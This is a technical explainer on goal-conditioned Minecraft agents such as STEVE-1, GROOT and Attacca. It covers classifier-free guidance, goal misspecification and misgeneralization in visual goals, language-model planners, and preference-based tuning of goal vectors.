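With guidance, STEVE-1 collected 7.5 times as much dirt and 15 times as much wood as with $w = 0$. Performance peaked at a $w$ of about 5 to 7 and then declined. Lifshitz and colleagues describe the improvement as orders of magnitude, although a 15-fold gain is only slightly more than one. The gains still make guidance one of the most important parts of the system.

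Wood may have benefited more because breaking a log takes about 60 attack actions in a row. An agent that keeps attacking with probability 0.95 at each step completes all 60 steps only 5% of the time, compared with 55% at a probability of 0.99. A small change in the probability at each step can therefore have a large effect on tasks that require many uninterrupted actions. Lifshitz and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

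The decline beyond $w = 7$ is consistent with over-optimization. Some actions look more diagnostic of the goal than they are, and a higher exponent makes the agent take them more often. The agent might also match the goal clip more closely while collecting less, for example by hitting trunks without walking over to pick up the logs.

But other explanations are plausible. The default behavior includes useful skills, such as finding the next tree or climbing out of a hole, and strong guidance reduces their influence. It also removes most of the randomness from the agent's choices. If the agent gets stuck against a block and the screen barely changes, it may keep pressing the same key. Rare actions can also lead to situations that are missing from the recordings, where the predictions with and without the goal are both unreliable.

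An unfamiliar goal could make those predictions worse. *DynaGuide* (2025) tested a goal-conditioned robot policy with goals that showed one object in the right position but the robot and all other objects in random positions. Average success fell below 10%, which the paper attributes to goals outside the policy's training distribution. A goal vector from STEVE-1's prior may also differ from the embedding of any real clip, and guidance would then amplify the policy's poorly trained response to it.

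Judging single actions also differs from judging whole attempts. *PrefPI* (2026), which uses guidance to steer robots toward preferred behavior, analyzes guidance as reweighting whole trajectories, but calls this an idealized abstraction because real systems apply guidance inside the action policy. For STEVE-1, $p(z \mid o,a)$ estimates the chance of reaching the goal if the agent takes one action and then acts like a recorded player. A strongly guided agent doesn't act that way, so the estimate becomes less relevant as $w$ increases.

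Recording the agent's closeness to the goal at each value of $w$ could distinguish these explanations. If the video kept getting closer to the goal clip while the amount of wood fell, over-optimization would be the likely cause. If closeness and the amount of wood both fell, the agent would probably just be acting less competently. For guidance, Lifshitz and colleagues report counts of things like wood and dirt, which can't show which explanation is right.

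### Guidance as policy improvement

Guidance can also correct a weakness of plain imitation. In the earlier cow example, 90% of players stood still, so the conditioned policy walks only 31% of the time, even though walking works four times as often as standing still. With accurate predictions, guidance raises this to 64% at $w = 1$, 88% at $w = 2$ and more than 99.9% at $w = 6$. The agent relies less on luck because the exponent amplifies the difference in how well the two actions work.

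*Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?* (2022) had already used guidance for a similar purpose. Its model learned from recordings of mixed quality, so the method combined guidance with less-random sampling to extract the best behavior instead of reproducing the recordings' weaknesses.

Frans and colleagues later explained when this should work. They consider policies of the form

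$$\pi(a \mid o) \;\propto\; \hat\pi(a \mid o)\, g\big(A(o,a)\big),$$

where $g$ is never negative and never decreases as the advantage rises. They prove that such a policy earns at least as much reward on average as the reference policy $\hat\pi$. The proof has two steps. In any one situation, giving more weight to actions with a higher advantage can't lower the average advantage. A standard theorem then extends the result from one decision to the whole task, provided that it holds in every situation.

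Hindsight relabeling fits this form because $p(z \mid o,a)$ serves as an action's value, and raising it to any positive power preserves the order of the actions. Ordinary goal-conditioned cloning uses a power of 1, and guidance uses a higher power without a separate model of rewards or values.

Like the earlier guarantee for relabeling, this one only compares the policy with unconditioned imitation. It doesn't guarantee that $w = 6$ beats $w = 0$, because the advantages are calculated as if the agent later returns to the reference policy. The theorem also assumes exact advantages and exact sampling. It defines improvement as reaching the specified goal, even if that goal only resembles what the user wanted.

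Frans and colleagues tested the method on 24 simulated tasks, including navigating mazes, moving cubes and solving puzzles. They used a total exponent of 3, which corresponds to $w = 2$ in STEVE-1's formula. Compared with the same type of policy without guidance, average success rose on 17 tasks, fell on three and stayed the same on four. It rose from 4% to 30% in one large maze and from 13% to 37% on a task that required moving a cube using camera images. Many of the other differences were small compared with the variation between training runs.

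They also tried two-level policies, where one level chooses intermediate goals and the other tries to reach them. Guidance at both levels raised success from 23% to 64% in a maze with a simulated humanoid, but lowered it from 75% to 57% in a simpler maze where the agent is a moving point.

Performance usually improved as the exponent increased, but on some tasks it fell beyond a certain point. Frans and colleagues suggest that the policy had moved too far from its data. The goals in these experiments came from the simulator's true state, such as the coordinates of a place in a maze, so an encoder that confused similar-looking clips can't explain the decline. Strong guidance can therefore reduce performance even when the goal is correct, which weakens the case for blaming STEVE-1's decline on its embeddings. But the experiments don't test whether guidance makes embedding errors worse.

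Another result suggests that the theory doesn't fully explain how guidance works. In separate experiments, Frans and colleagues used a value function, a network that estimates future reward, to label actions as better or worse than average. A perfect classifier would give each action a probability of 0 or 1, up to a constant, and raising those numbers to a higher power wouldn't change the policy. In practice, changing the exponent could still improve performance, so some of the benefit must come from how guidance interacts with imperfect networks.

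### When guidance makes control worse

In *Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models*, Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2023) found a much worse effect. They trained diffusion policies, which generate an action by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. In a simulated kitchen, a robot arm learned from people who each performed four tasks, such as opening a microwave or moving a kettle. The guidance formula was the same as STEVE-1's, but the condition was the current observation instead of a goal.

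| Guidance | Completed at least four tasks | Turned on the bottom burner first | First task was something else or failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w = 0$ | 63% | 7.3% | 0.7% |
| $w = 1$ | 61% | 12.7% | 0.0% |
| $w = 4$ | 45% | 17.0% | 2.0% |
| $w = 8$ | 8% | 24.7% | 25.6% |

People started with the bottom burner only about 10% of the time. Pearce and colleagues explain the shift with the implicit classifier described above. Guidance favors actions that are specific to an observation, even when most people would do something more ordinary. But starting with a less common task doesn't by itself prevent the robot from completing three more. The collapse at $w = 8$ probably also reflects badly formed movements, since a quarter of the attempts failed at the start or began with something else.

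This result doesn't transfer directly to STEVE-1. Pearce and colleagues subtracted a prediction made without the kitchen observation, so guidance favored actions that were unusual compared with behavior across all situations. In STEVE-1, both predictions are conditioned on the same frames and differ only in the goal. Its guidance therefore favors actions that players take more often than usual, given what is on the screen, before a clip like the goal.

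So, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Behavior Cloning via Self-Guidance and Adaptive Chunking*, also report that classifier-free guidance on observations works poorly for control. They got better results by changing which prediction they subtracted. One version subtracts the prediction of an undertrained copy of the policy, which should exaggerate whatever further training improved. Their own method subtracts the prediction that the policy makes from a slightly older observation. The resulting policy is

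$$\pi_w(a) \;\propto\; \pi(a \mid o_t) \left(\frac{\pi(a \mid o_t)}{\pi(a \mid o_{t-\Delta t})}\right)^{w},$$

which favors actions that fit what has just changed. The best $w$ increased as they made the environment noisier. Together with a rule for deciding when to plan new movements, this method outperformed the ordinary diffusion policy by 23.25%. The same formula can help or hurt, depending on what the difference between the predictions represents.

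Guidance on a goal or instruction can still make a policy less reliable. *ACG* (2025) notes that guidance has improved goal-conditioned imitation, but often makes vision-language-action models unstable when the condition dropped to compute it is the instruction. The paper attributes this to nearly identical instructions producing very different predicted movements. In *Learning Robust Visuomotor Policies via Dynamics Alignment* (2025), the condition was a prediction of what the robot would see next. The policy picked up a cube in 96% of trials without extra guidance, and in 86% to 92% at five stronger settings. This is only one task, and a policy that already succeeds 96% of the time has little room to improve.

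Guidance exaggerates the difference between the predictions made with and without the instruction. A robot's movement is a list of real numbers, so guidance can produce a movement larger than either prediction. For example, if the arm would move 2 cm without the instruction and 5 cm with it, adding four times the difference to the first prediction gives 14 cm. STEVE-1 largely avoids this problem because it assigns new probabilities to a fixed set of actions, and guidance can't add an action to that set.

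*Habilis-β* (2026), which describes a vision-language-action model for robots, warns that strong guidance can cause overly aggressive motion. To prevent this, it rescales the guided output to the same length as the output predicted with the instruction. This limits the size of the correction but leaves a wrong direction unchanged. *Policy Gradient Guidance Enables Test Time Control* (2025) added guidance to PPO and found that omitting the condition during part of training, as STEVE-1 does, worked with discrete actions but was unstable with continuous ones.

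In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) train robots to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. They do not rely on strong guidance, and warn that high guidance weights can push movements to the extremes of what the policy can produce. They label an action as good if its estimated advantage exceeds a threshold, and train the policy with and without these labels. At run time, they give the policy the "good" label, by default without extra guidance. To make the robot more selective, they raise the threshold before training instead of increasing the guidance weight afterward.

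The full method more than doubled the number of successful attempts per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. This doesn't show how much the threshold contributed, because the robots also learned from their own attempts and from human corrections. A threshold keeps the policy closer to sampling, since it imitates all the actions that pass instead of favoring the most diagnostic one. But the advantage estimates come from a value function trained on people's judgments of whether each attempt succeeded. STEVE-1's relabeled recordings contain no such judgments, so applying this method to them would require a person or another model to decide which attempts had followed the instruction.

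## What a goal clip fails to say

Stronger guidance makes STEVE-1 pursue its goal vector more decisively, which helps only if the vector represents what the person wanted. A clip of someone punching a cow also shows a meadow, a time of day, a camera angle and a bare fist. The person who chose it probably cares about the punch and the cow, but nothing in the clip marks them as more important than the rest.

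Hindsight relabeling doesn't mark which details of a goal clip matter. During training, each clip comes from the same recording as the actions it labels, so its animals, terrain and light match what the player saw a few seconds earlier. At run time, they rarely match the agent's surroundings. Lifshitz and colleagues took their visual goals from recorded play and tested the agent in worlds generated from different seeds. The policy therefore has to ignore some differences between the clip and the agent's surroundings, but its training includes no examples of which ones.

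### Punching the wrong animal

Given the cow clip, STEVE-1 may run to the nearest animal and punch it instead of a cow. Lifshitz and colleagues list this kind of overgeneralization among the agent's most common mistakes and relate it to goal misgeneralization.

The comparison fits fairly well. The training labels were right, since a clip of someone punching a cow labeled only play that led to a punched cow. But a player has to stand next to a cow to punch it, so the cow was usually also the nearest animal. "Punch this kind of animal" and "punch the nearest animal" would therefore have predicted almost the same keypresses. The predictions differ when a sheep stands closer than the cow, and the recordings may contain few such moments.

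The embedding may instead be at fault. If MineCLIP gives nearly the same vector to clips of punching a cow and punching a sheep, the policy can't distinguish the two goals, however varied its training. MineCLIP does seem to recognize animals, because its score is high when the named animal is in view, but the animal may account for only a small part of the vector. Training a simple classifier to name the animal from the goal vector would help settle this. If the classifier succeeded, the vector would contain the information and the policy would be failing to use it. Lifshitz and colleagues report no such test.

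They think the looseness probably comes from MineCLIP's embeddings and is often useful. The exact animals or blocks in a clip are very often missing from the agent's surroundings, so a closely related action may be the best one available. If no cow is nearby, punching a sheep might be better than wandering around, though not for a person who wanted beef. But the agent can make the same substitution when a cow is standing just behind the sheep, and the clip doesn't indicate whether a substitute is acceptable.

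Lifshitz and colleagues also report that this tendency decreases with more training data, but they leave measuring the trend to later work and give only one example. When they asked a model trained on less data to look up and punch a tree for a log, it often looked into the air and punched nothing. A model trained on more data first walked to a nearby tree and then looked up. Punching without a tree is a different mistake from punching sheep when the clip shows a cow, so the example doesn't show that a better-trained model stops making the second mistake.

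The agent also confuses goals whose clips have a lot in common. The team watched videos of the agent pursuing 11 visual goals and judged by hand what it achieved. For eight of the goals, it achieved the intended one more often than any other. For the other three, it broke wood more often than leaves, explored more often than it swam, and swam more often than it went underwater. A clip of breaking leaves probably also shows a trunk, and swimming at the surface looks a lot like swimming just below it.

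### Blocks that stay whole

When a visual goal showed a player hitting a block without breaking it, STEVE-1 avoided breaking blocks. Relabeling teaches the policy which actions come before a given clip, and a player who has already broken the block can't appear in a clip where it is still whole. A person would take the same clip to mean "break this block", because players normally hit blocks to break them. The policy had learned its training labels correctly, but the goal was misspecified because the clip showed something other than what the person wanted.

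Guidance can turn a slight tendency to stop into a near certainty. Suppose that an agent is about to break a block, and that without a goal it keeps hitting with probability 0.95. Given a clip of an unbroken block, the probability falls to 0.90, because some players who reached such a clip had paused. At $w = 7$, which Lifshitz and colleagues used for visual goals, the weights are

$$\frac{0.90^{8}}{0.95^{7}} \approx 0.62 \ \text{ for hitting}, \qquad \frac{0.10^{8}}{0.05^{7}} = 12.8 \ \text{ for stopping},$$

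so the agent keeps hitting only about 5% of the time. The starting probabilities are invented, but the example shows how a goal that barely affects the unguided policy can reverse the behavior of the guided one.

The mistake also suggests that MineCLIP's vectors contain some information about whether a block breaks. If they didn't, a clip of an unbroken block would have worked as well as any other clip of digging. A more detailed encoder can therefore make a badly chosen clip more harmful, because the policy can follow details that whoever chose the clip never noticed.

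To correct this, the team moved the mined clips eight steps later, which probably helps with some blocks more than others. Breaking a log takes 60 attack steps, so a 16-frame clip from before the break can end at any step from 16 to 59. The shift brings the break into the clip only if the clip originally ended at step 52 or later, which is 8 of the 44 possibilities, or 18%. The search doesn't pick moments evenly, so the real share may be quite different. But dirt breaks much faster than wood, which could be one reason the mined clips helped with dirt but not with wood.

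Newer video-text models also confuse an action with its result. Sethuraman and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts "eating a banana" when the video shows someone only peeling it. To correct this, they crop training videos to the beginning, middle or end of an event and rewrite the caption to match what remains.

*GenState-AI* (2026) measures a similar error with AI-generated videos that emphasize how an event ends. For each text query, a model ranks the correct video against a "temporal" mismatch, which shows the wrong motion or action, and a "semantic" mismatch. LanguageBind, an existing video-text embedding model, ranked the correct video first in 107 of 154 cases, the temporal mismatch in 45 (29%) and the semantic mismatch in 2. A model that ignored motion and outcome should prefer the temporal mismatch about as often as the correct video, so LanguageBind does detect them,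 but not reliably.

### A tower made of logs

When Lifshitz and colleagues asked STEVE-1 directly for a tower, it almost never succeeded. But after about 60 million frames of training, it sometimes gathered logs first and then built a small tower. They think it did this because their goal clip shows someone building a tower out of logs.

A person who wants a tower may not care what it is made of, or may want logs in particular. The agent's choice of material seems to depend on what it already has. In another experiment, STEVE-1 received a clip of someone getting dirt and later the tower clip. Half the time, it succeeded in building a tower from its dirt. If this was the same tower clip, as seems likely, the logs in it affected the agent when its inventory was empty but didn't stop it from building with dirt it already had.

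The policy may gather logs before building a tower because it responds to the same vector in two different situations, rather than because it plans. An agent without any blocks can't build a log tower within the ten seconds that its training goals covered. The closest behavior it has learned may be chopping trees, since the vector also represents logs. Once it has logs, the same vector leads it to build.

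Using the clip as the target of a similarity reward would have the same problem. If the clip shows a log tower, a dirt tower could score lower even if the person would be happy with either, so training could reinforce collecting unnecessary logs. A sentence can leave out the material, but STEVE-1's prior has to generate a plausible video embedding from it, which may still represent a particular material.

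### Learning the goal space together with the policy

STEVE-1's visual goals show the last 0.8 seconds of an activity. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *GROOT*, point out that showing an outcome leaves out the procedure; a picture of a finished house, for example, doesn't show how to build it. Their agent, GROOT, takes a longer reference clip as its goal. It learns to encode goals while it learns to act, using gameplay video without text, and doesn't use MineCLIP or any other contrastive model.

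The method starts from predicting the next frames of a video. Suppose a player with an axe is standing in front of a tree, and some recorded players chop it while others walk around it. The prediction depends on how the game responds to actions and on whether this player intends to chop. The game works the same way for everyone, so the goal vector only needs to represent the player's intention.

In training, a video encoder takes in a whole segment of play and produces a distribution $q(g \mid o_{1:T})$ over goal embeddings $g$. The policy receives a sample from it and learns to imitate the actions in that same segment. Another encoder sees only the earlier observations and produces its own distribution, $p(g \mid o_{1:t})$. Leaving out the sum over time in the right-hand term, the loss is

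$$\mathbb{E}_{g \sim q}\left[-\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, g)\right] + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(g \mid o_{1:T}) \,\|\, p(g \mid o_{1:t})\big).$$

The left term is the cloning loss. The right term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalizes information in the goal that the model couldn't have predicted from the past. Without this penalty, the encoder could store every move the player makes in $g$, and the policy would only have to decode them. After training, the user supplies a reference clip and the policy receives the mean of the encoder's distribution.

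GROOT did much better than STEVE-1 on building and tool use, where procedure matters most, but STEVE-1 with visual goals did better at crafting. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the goal space, because the two agents also differ in architecture and training.

### Mechanical imitation and posterior collapse

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GROOT-2*, found a weakness in this approach, which they call latent space ambiguity. Very different goal spaces can achieve nearly the same loss. They describe the possibilities with the ratio

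$$R = \frac{\mathrm{BC}}{\mathrm{BC} + \mathrm{KL}},$$

where BC is the cloning loss and KL is the penalty on information in the goal. For example, one model might have a cloning loss of 2 and a KL of 8, and another a cloning loss of 8 and a KL of 2. Both total 10, but $R$ is 0.2 for the first model and 0.8 for the second.

When $R$ is close to 0, the goal vector contains almost the whole sequence of actions, and the policy can reproduce them without using its observations. Cai and colleagues call this mechanical imitation. When $R$ is close to 1, the vector has no effect on behavior, which is known as posterior collapse. A useful goal space lies between the two, where the vector represents something like which object to interact with and the policy determines the movements from its observations.

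In one example of this danger, the reference clip shows a player walking forward underground and mining a diamond. In another cave, a policy that copies the player's path walks into lava, while a policy that has encoded "mine the diamond" goes around the lava and reaches the diamonds.

$R$ indicates only how much information the goal contains. A vector that stores the player's path could have the same $R$ as one that stores the target's color, but only the color would help in a new cave. Changing the weight of the KL penalty therefore can't guarantee that the goal space represents what people care about.

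STEVE-1 can't have exactly these problems, because MineCLIP's encoder stays fixed while the policy trains. But its tendency to ignore the goal resembles posterior collapse, and its relabeling also allows mechanical imitation. Goals are about 108 steps apart on average, and each goal clip covers the last 16 frames before its goal, so in roughly one training step in seven, the clip already shows the result of the action the policy has to predict. Copying movement from the clip reduces the loss at those steps, which might help explain why a less-trained STEVE-1 looked up and punched the air.

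### Using labels to shape the goal space

Cai and colleagues address the ambiguity by adding labels to some of the recordings. GROOT-2 still trains on unlabeled play with a loss like GROOT's, which compares the goal from the whole clip with a guess based on its first frame. For a recording with a written label $\ell$, another encoder turns the label into a distribution $e(z \mid \ell)$ over the same goal vectors, and the loss becomes

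$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim e(z \mid \ell)}\left[-\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, z)\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim e(z \mid \ell)}\big[\log e(z \mid o_{1:N})\big].$$

The left-hand term trains the policy to reproduce the play from a goal that comes only from the label. A label like "mine the diamond" doesn't include the player's path, so the policy has to work out the path from its observations. The right-hand term trains only the video encoder, moving its encoding of each clip toward the label's goal vector so that the vector has a high probability given the clip.

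Training then pushes two clips with the same label but different paths toward the same goal vector, which makes the path less useful as part of the goal. By contrast, STEVE-1 uses its labels only to train the prior, and they never change how MineCLIP represents a clip.

The team tested both losses on Language Table, a simulation in which a robot arm pushes colored blocks around a table:

| Version of GROOT-2 | Instruction | Success rate |
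|---|---|---|
| Full | Reference video | 76% |
| Without the loss on labeled play | Reference video | 10% |
| Full | Text | 82% |
| Without the loss on unlabeled play | Text | 12% |

When trained without the loss on labeled play, the agent copied the arm's path in the reference video and ignored the colors and shapes of the blocks. Cai and colleagues write that this version completed no tasks, but their table lists 10%. They also say that without the loss on unlabeled play, the video encoder learned low-level action sequences and the language encoder's goals collapsed.

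These results, particularly the copied arm movements, support the team's account, but they don't test the spectrum itself. The team doesn't report $R$ for these versions or show that success peaks between the extremes. Language Table is also a favorable case for labels, because the benchmark defines its tasks in language and the arm's exact path hardly matters. In Minecraft, the original GROOT could already follow many reference clips without labels. Its weakness was clearer in hunting, where it kept repeating the attack while GROOT-2 followed the animal.

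Labels covered about 35% of the Minecraft data and half of the Language Table data, though Cai and colleagues describe the amount of labeled play as relatively small. On Language Table, the success rate with text instructions rose from 10% without labels to 65% with a quarter of the recordings labeled and 82% with half. Increasing the share to 80% added only one percentage point. A similar method for STEVE-1 would probably need far more labeling than its prior did.

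Labels also can't remove the ambiguity of an individual clip. Cai and colleagues suggest this as a reason GROOT-2 did slightly worse with reference videos than with text. A video of the arm pushing one block up to another could mean "push it to that block" or "push it to a place relative to that block". Both descriptions fit the video, but they require different movements when the blocks start elsewhere.

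### Copying the view instead of reaching the target

*Attacca* (Seo and Yoon, 2026) tested this kind of mistake directly on another Minecraft agent, ROCKET-2. Its goal is a still image in which a mask marks the target object, such as an ore or an animal. ROCKET-2 doesn't use video-text embeddings, but its training goals, much like STEVE-1's, come from the same recordings as the actions it imitates.

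Seo and Yoon fine-tuned ROCKET-2 on their own recordings and gave it the task of mining diamond ore or an oak log. They used three kinds of goal image. One showed the target from close up in the agent's current world, another showed it from far away in the same world, and the last came from a different world. They gave the same kinds of goal to Attacca, their own agent, which started from ROCKET-2's weights and trained on the same recordings. These are the success rates over 100 episodes each:

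| Agent | Close, same world | Far, same world | Different world |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROCKET-2, fine-tuned | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Attacca | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

ROCKET-2 did about equally badly with the far image and the image from another world, given a standard error of 0.04 to 0.05 on each rate. The far image had a mask over the correct target and came from the agent's own world, so an unfamiliar background can't be the whole explanation.

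Individual episodes suggest why ROCKET-2 failed. With a far goal image, it located the diamond ore and walked toward it, but then backed away and stopped where its view matched the image. With a goal image from another world, it located the ore at first but then lost track of it and walked past. Seo and Yoon conclude that ROCKET-2 tries to reproduce the goal's view instead of reaching the masked target. With a close-up image, both strategies bring the agent within reach of the ore, so a test using only close-ups would not show which one it uses.

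This is a clearer case of goal misgeneralization than the punched sheep, because ROCKET-2 could identify the target and still pursued something else. But the explanation is based on a few episodes, and the success rates show only that the choice of image matters.

### Drawing the goals from other worlds

In Attacca, Seo and Yoon instead pair each recording with a randomly chosen goal image of the same type of target from a different world, and they draw a new image every time the recording comes up. If the player mines an oak log, the goal might show an oak in a desert, in a valley or beside a lake. Reproducing the view in the goal image no longer helps to predict the player's actions. The type of target is the only feature that always matches, so the policy learns to rely on it.

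The gains may not come only from using goals from other worlds. Attacca also learns to predict where the target is in its current view and which phase it should be in (searching, approaching or interacting). No experiment removes only the goals from other worlds. The closest one switches off the phases and stops feeding the predicted target location back into the policy. That version still completed a three-stage diamond-pickaxe task in 50% of episodes, compared with 54% for the full agent and 8% for fine-tuned ROCKET-2. The difference from ROCKET-2 was much smaller on two other tasks. The reduced version still trained on target masks, so its advantage could come from the goals, the masks or both.

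It is also unclear how strongly the result applies to STEVE-1. Both agents train on goals taken from the recording they are learning to imitate, and both can reduce their training loss by matching features that the user doesn't care about. But ROCKET-2 receives a detailed image, while STEVE-1 receives 512 numbers from MineCLIP, an encoder trained to match clips with narration. Players seldom describe their exact camera angle, so MineCLIP may discard much of the information needed to copy a view. STEVE-1 also follows many visual goals in worlds other than the clip's own, but those goals clearly show someone completing the task, so they may work for the same reason as ROCKET-2's close-ups.

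A direct test would give STEVE-1 several clips of the same activity, filmed from different distances and in different places, and compare the results. Designers could also try Attacca's remedy by labeling a stretch of tree-chopping with a clip of tree-chopping from another world, but they would have to decide which clips show the same activity. If they used MineCLIP's similarity score, the policy would train on false positives that relabeling had kept out. They could use events recorded by the game instead, but then the agent would learn only the distinctions that someone had written rules for.

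Seo and Yoon avoid that problem by recording each demonstration for a known target and getting the masks from the game's renderer. But Attacca's training uses goals from other worlds, so the policy can't learn to treat a picture of a particular house as a request to go to that house. The training discards location, which would be the important part for a user who wants the agent to return home.

### What video-text embeddings leave out

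Besides containing too much, a goal can be missing information that the person considers essential. The order of events is the best-studied example. It matters even in a clip that lasts 0.8 seconds, because someone placing a block looks much like someone breaking one with the video reversed. *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (2026) describes a way to check whether a model uses order. The researchers trained an existing video-search model to be more sensitive to time, then measured its improvement on normal and reversed test clips without changing the text. If the improvement is $\Delta_{\text{orig}}$ on normal clips and $\Delta_{\text{rev}}$ on reversed ones, the share that depends on order is

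$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{orig}} - \Delta_{\text{rev}}}{2\,\Delta_{\text{orig}}}.$$

If a model gains 10 points on normal clips and loses 10 on reversed ones, the share of its improvement attributed to time order is 100%. If it gains 10 on both, the share is 0%. The measured share was 77% and 78% on two test sets but 29% on a third. Training can therefore make an embedding more sensitive to order, but a better score on a test that seems to involve time may have another cause.

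Sethuraman and colleagues found that mismatched pairs alone were not enough to teach order, even when they made the mismatches difficult. A caption for "A then B" shares almost all its content with one for "B then A", so they added a loss that requires a minimum difference in similarity:

$$\max\big(0,\; 0.2 + \mathrm{sim}(v, t^-) - \mathrm{sim}(v, t^+)\big),$$

where $t^+$ is the correct caption for video $v$ and $t^-$ is the altered one. If their similarities are 0.30 and 0.28, the model already ranks them correctly, but the loss is still 0.18. Their model has 0.4 billion parameters and outperformed models with 7 billion on tests of temporal understanding, so this weakness doesn't simply disappear as models get larger.

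Negation is a problem for both text and video. Huang and colleagues found that adding "not" to an instruction can leave its similarity score high. Sethuraman and colleagues include negated captions among the mismatched examples they train on, which may help with text. But a clip of tree-chopping with an unharmed sheep in the background looks the same whether the player spared the sheep or never noticed it. Hindsight relabeling uses what happened as the goal, so it has no label for what the player deliberately avoided.

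Quantities are also hard to specify in a short clip. Seo and Yoon state that Attacca's goal image doesn't encode counts, so a scripted controller tracks how many diamond ores the agent has to mine. STEVE-1's goal clips can show a log breaking but not exactly ten logs being collected. In the dirt tower experiment, Lifshitz and colleagues switched from one clip to the next after a fixed number of steps instead of specifying an amount of dirt.

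A clip can also leave unclear which object the person means. If a cow and a sheep are both in view, a mask or the word "cow" can identify the cow, but the clip alone may not distinguish the target from the background. Seo and Yoon attribute STEVE-1's poor performance on their tasks partly to weak recognition of particular objects across environments. Their tasks don't isolate this problem, because the target starts out of view and the agent must also search for it.

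Attacca specifies more of the request outside the image. The mask identifies the object, a separate input gives the type of interaction, and the controller handles counts. This removes several ambiguities, but someone has to define the types of interaction before training. STEVE-1 has no such list, so it accepts any clip or sentence.

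## Choosing and tuning the goal vector after training

A goal clip can't specify a quantity or a long series of steps, but a person or program can supply both by changing the goal while the agent plays. When Lifshitz and colleagues gave STEVE-1 only a clip of someone crafting wooden planks, it almost never succeeded. It made planks 70% of the time when they first gave it a clip of gathering logs and switched to the crafting clip after a fixed number of steps. The dirt-and-tower sequence described earlier worked 50% of the time. Packed relabeling probably helps, because it also changes the goal partway through STEVE-1's training sequences.

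Both sequences became more reliable as training continued. Lifshitz and colleagues suggest this is because a sequence succeeds only if every step does. For example, if each step succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five steps in a five-step sequence succeed 59% of the time. If each step succeeds 98% of the time, all five succeed 90% of the time.

### Language models as planners

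In these experiments, people wrote the plan and picked the clips. In *JARVIS-1* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2023), a multimodal language model with a memory does the planning. It takes the player's instruction and the agent's view of the game and produces a plan for a controller to carry out. In an example from *Optimus-2* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2025), the subgoals for "I need a wooden pickaxe" are to chop a tree, craft four planks, craft a crafting table, craft two sticks and craft the pickaxe. If the controller is STEVE-1, its prior turns each written subgoal into a goal vector.

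An agent with a planner and a controller can fail because of either part or the connection between them. The planner is at fault if it sets mining iron ore as the subgoal when the agent has only a wooden pickaxe, which can't mine iron. The controller is at fault if it receives a clear goal of chopping a tree but moves the agent away from a tree right next to it. The connection is at fault if the subgoal is sensible and within the controller's abilities, but its wording produces a poor goal vector.

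Li and colleagues compared several planners and controllers. DEPS and Optimus-1 are other planners based on language models. GOAP is Optimus-2's own controller, which takes the subgoal as text and processes it with a language model instead of adding an embedding to the visual features. These are average success rates for groups of tasks:

| Planner | Controller | Wood | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
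| GPT-4V alone | STEVE-1 | 41% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4V alone | GOAP | 50% | 31% | 12% | 1% |
| DEPS | STEVE-1 | 77% | 48% | 16% | 1% |
| JARVIS-1 | STEVE-1 | 93% | 89% | 36% | 8% |
| Optimus-1 | STEVE-1 | 98% | 92% | 46% | 11% |
| Optimus-2 | GOAP | 99% | 93% | 53% | 13% |

Better planning raised success on the iron tasks from 0% to 46% with STEVE-1 as the controller, while a better controller raised it only to 12% with GPT-4V as the planner. Optimus-2 uses Optimus-1's planner, so the last two rows differ mainly in the controller, which added 7 points. These results fit poorly with Li and colleagues' claim that the controller is now the bottleneck. However, their setup lets the agent craft and smelt with a single command, so the controller doesn't have to move items around a menu with the mouse, which is difficult.

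The controller mattered more when the instructions were loosely worded. With GPT-4V as the planner, STEVE-1 made a rail in 10% of attempts and GOAP in 47%. With another language model, GLM-4V, the rates were 0% and 39%. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to STEVE-1's weak understanding of language, and show it failing to follow "I need some iron ores, what should I do?" But a planner could have rewritten that question as "mine iron ore", so it isn't clear that the controller was at fault. GPT-4V with GOAP also made a diamond pickaxe in 16% of attempts in this experiment but averaged 1% on the diamond tasks in the table, so the two experiments may not have used the same planner.

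*Mrsteve* (2024) also treats low-level controllers as a frequent bottleneck, but attributes most of their failures to a lack of episodic memory. Suppose an agent passes a cow while looking for wood and later gets the subgoal of hunting a cow. A controller without episodic memory has to search again, and no choice of goal vector can supply the cow's location. The paper therefore gives the controller a record of what it saw, where and when.

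### Preference Goal Tuning

Zhao, Lian and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Goal Tuning*, adjust the goal vector itself, without changing the policy. The vector has 512 numbers, while the policy they fine-tuned for comparison has about 86 million weights. Starting from the embedding of an ordinary prompt, they repeat four steps:

1. Let the frozen policy play with the current vector, $g_{\text{ref}}$. The main text puts the number of trajectories at around 100, but the list of settings gives 180 preferred and 180 rejected ones.
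2. Rank the trajectories, using either human judgment or the game's reward, and keep the best and the worst.
3. Pair good trajectories with bad ones at random, and adjust a copy of the vector, $g$, to reduce the loss below.
4. Use the result as the new $g_{\text{ref}}$ and start again. Performance kept improving for up to three rounds.

The loss comes from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method for training language models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers:

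$$\mathcal{L}(g) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \sigma(\beta\Delta)\big],$$

$$\Delta = \sum_t \left[\log\frac{\pi(a^w_t \mid s^w_t, g)}{\pi(a^w_t \mid s^w_t, g_{\text{ref}})} - \log\frac{\pi(a^l_t \mid s^l_t, g)}{\pi(a^l_t \mid s^l_t, g_{\text{ref}})}\right].$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s, g)$ is the probability that the frozen policy takes action $a$ in situation $s$ with goal $g$, and $w$ and $l$ mark a pair's winning and losing trajectories. The left-hand logarithm is positive when the new vector makes the winner's action more likely than the old one did, and the right-hand logarithm measures the same thing for the loser. $\Delta$ therefore grows as the new vector favors the winner over the loser. The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns $\Delta$ into a probability of preferring the winner, and $\beta$, which is 0.6 in the Minecraft experiments, controls how sharply that probability responds to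 $\Delta$. The loss doesn't require a model of the game, because an action's effect on the world doesn't depend on the goal.

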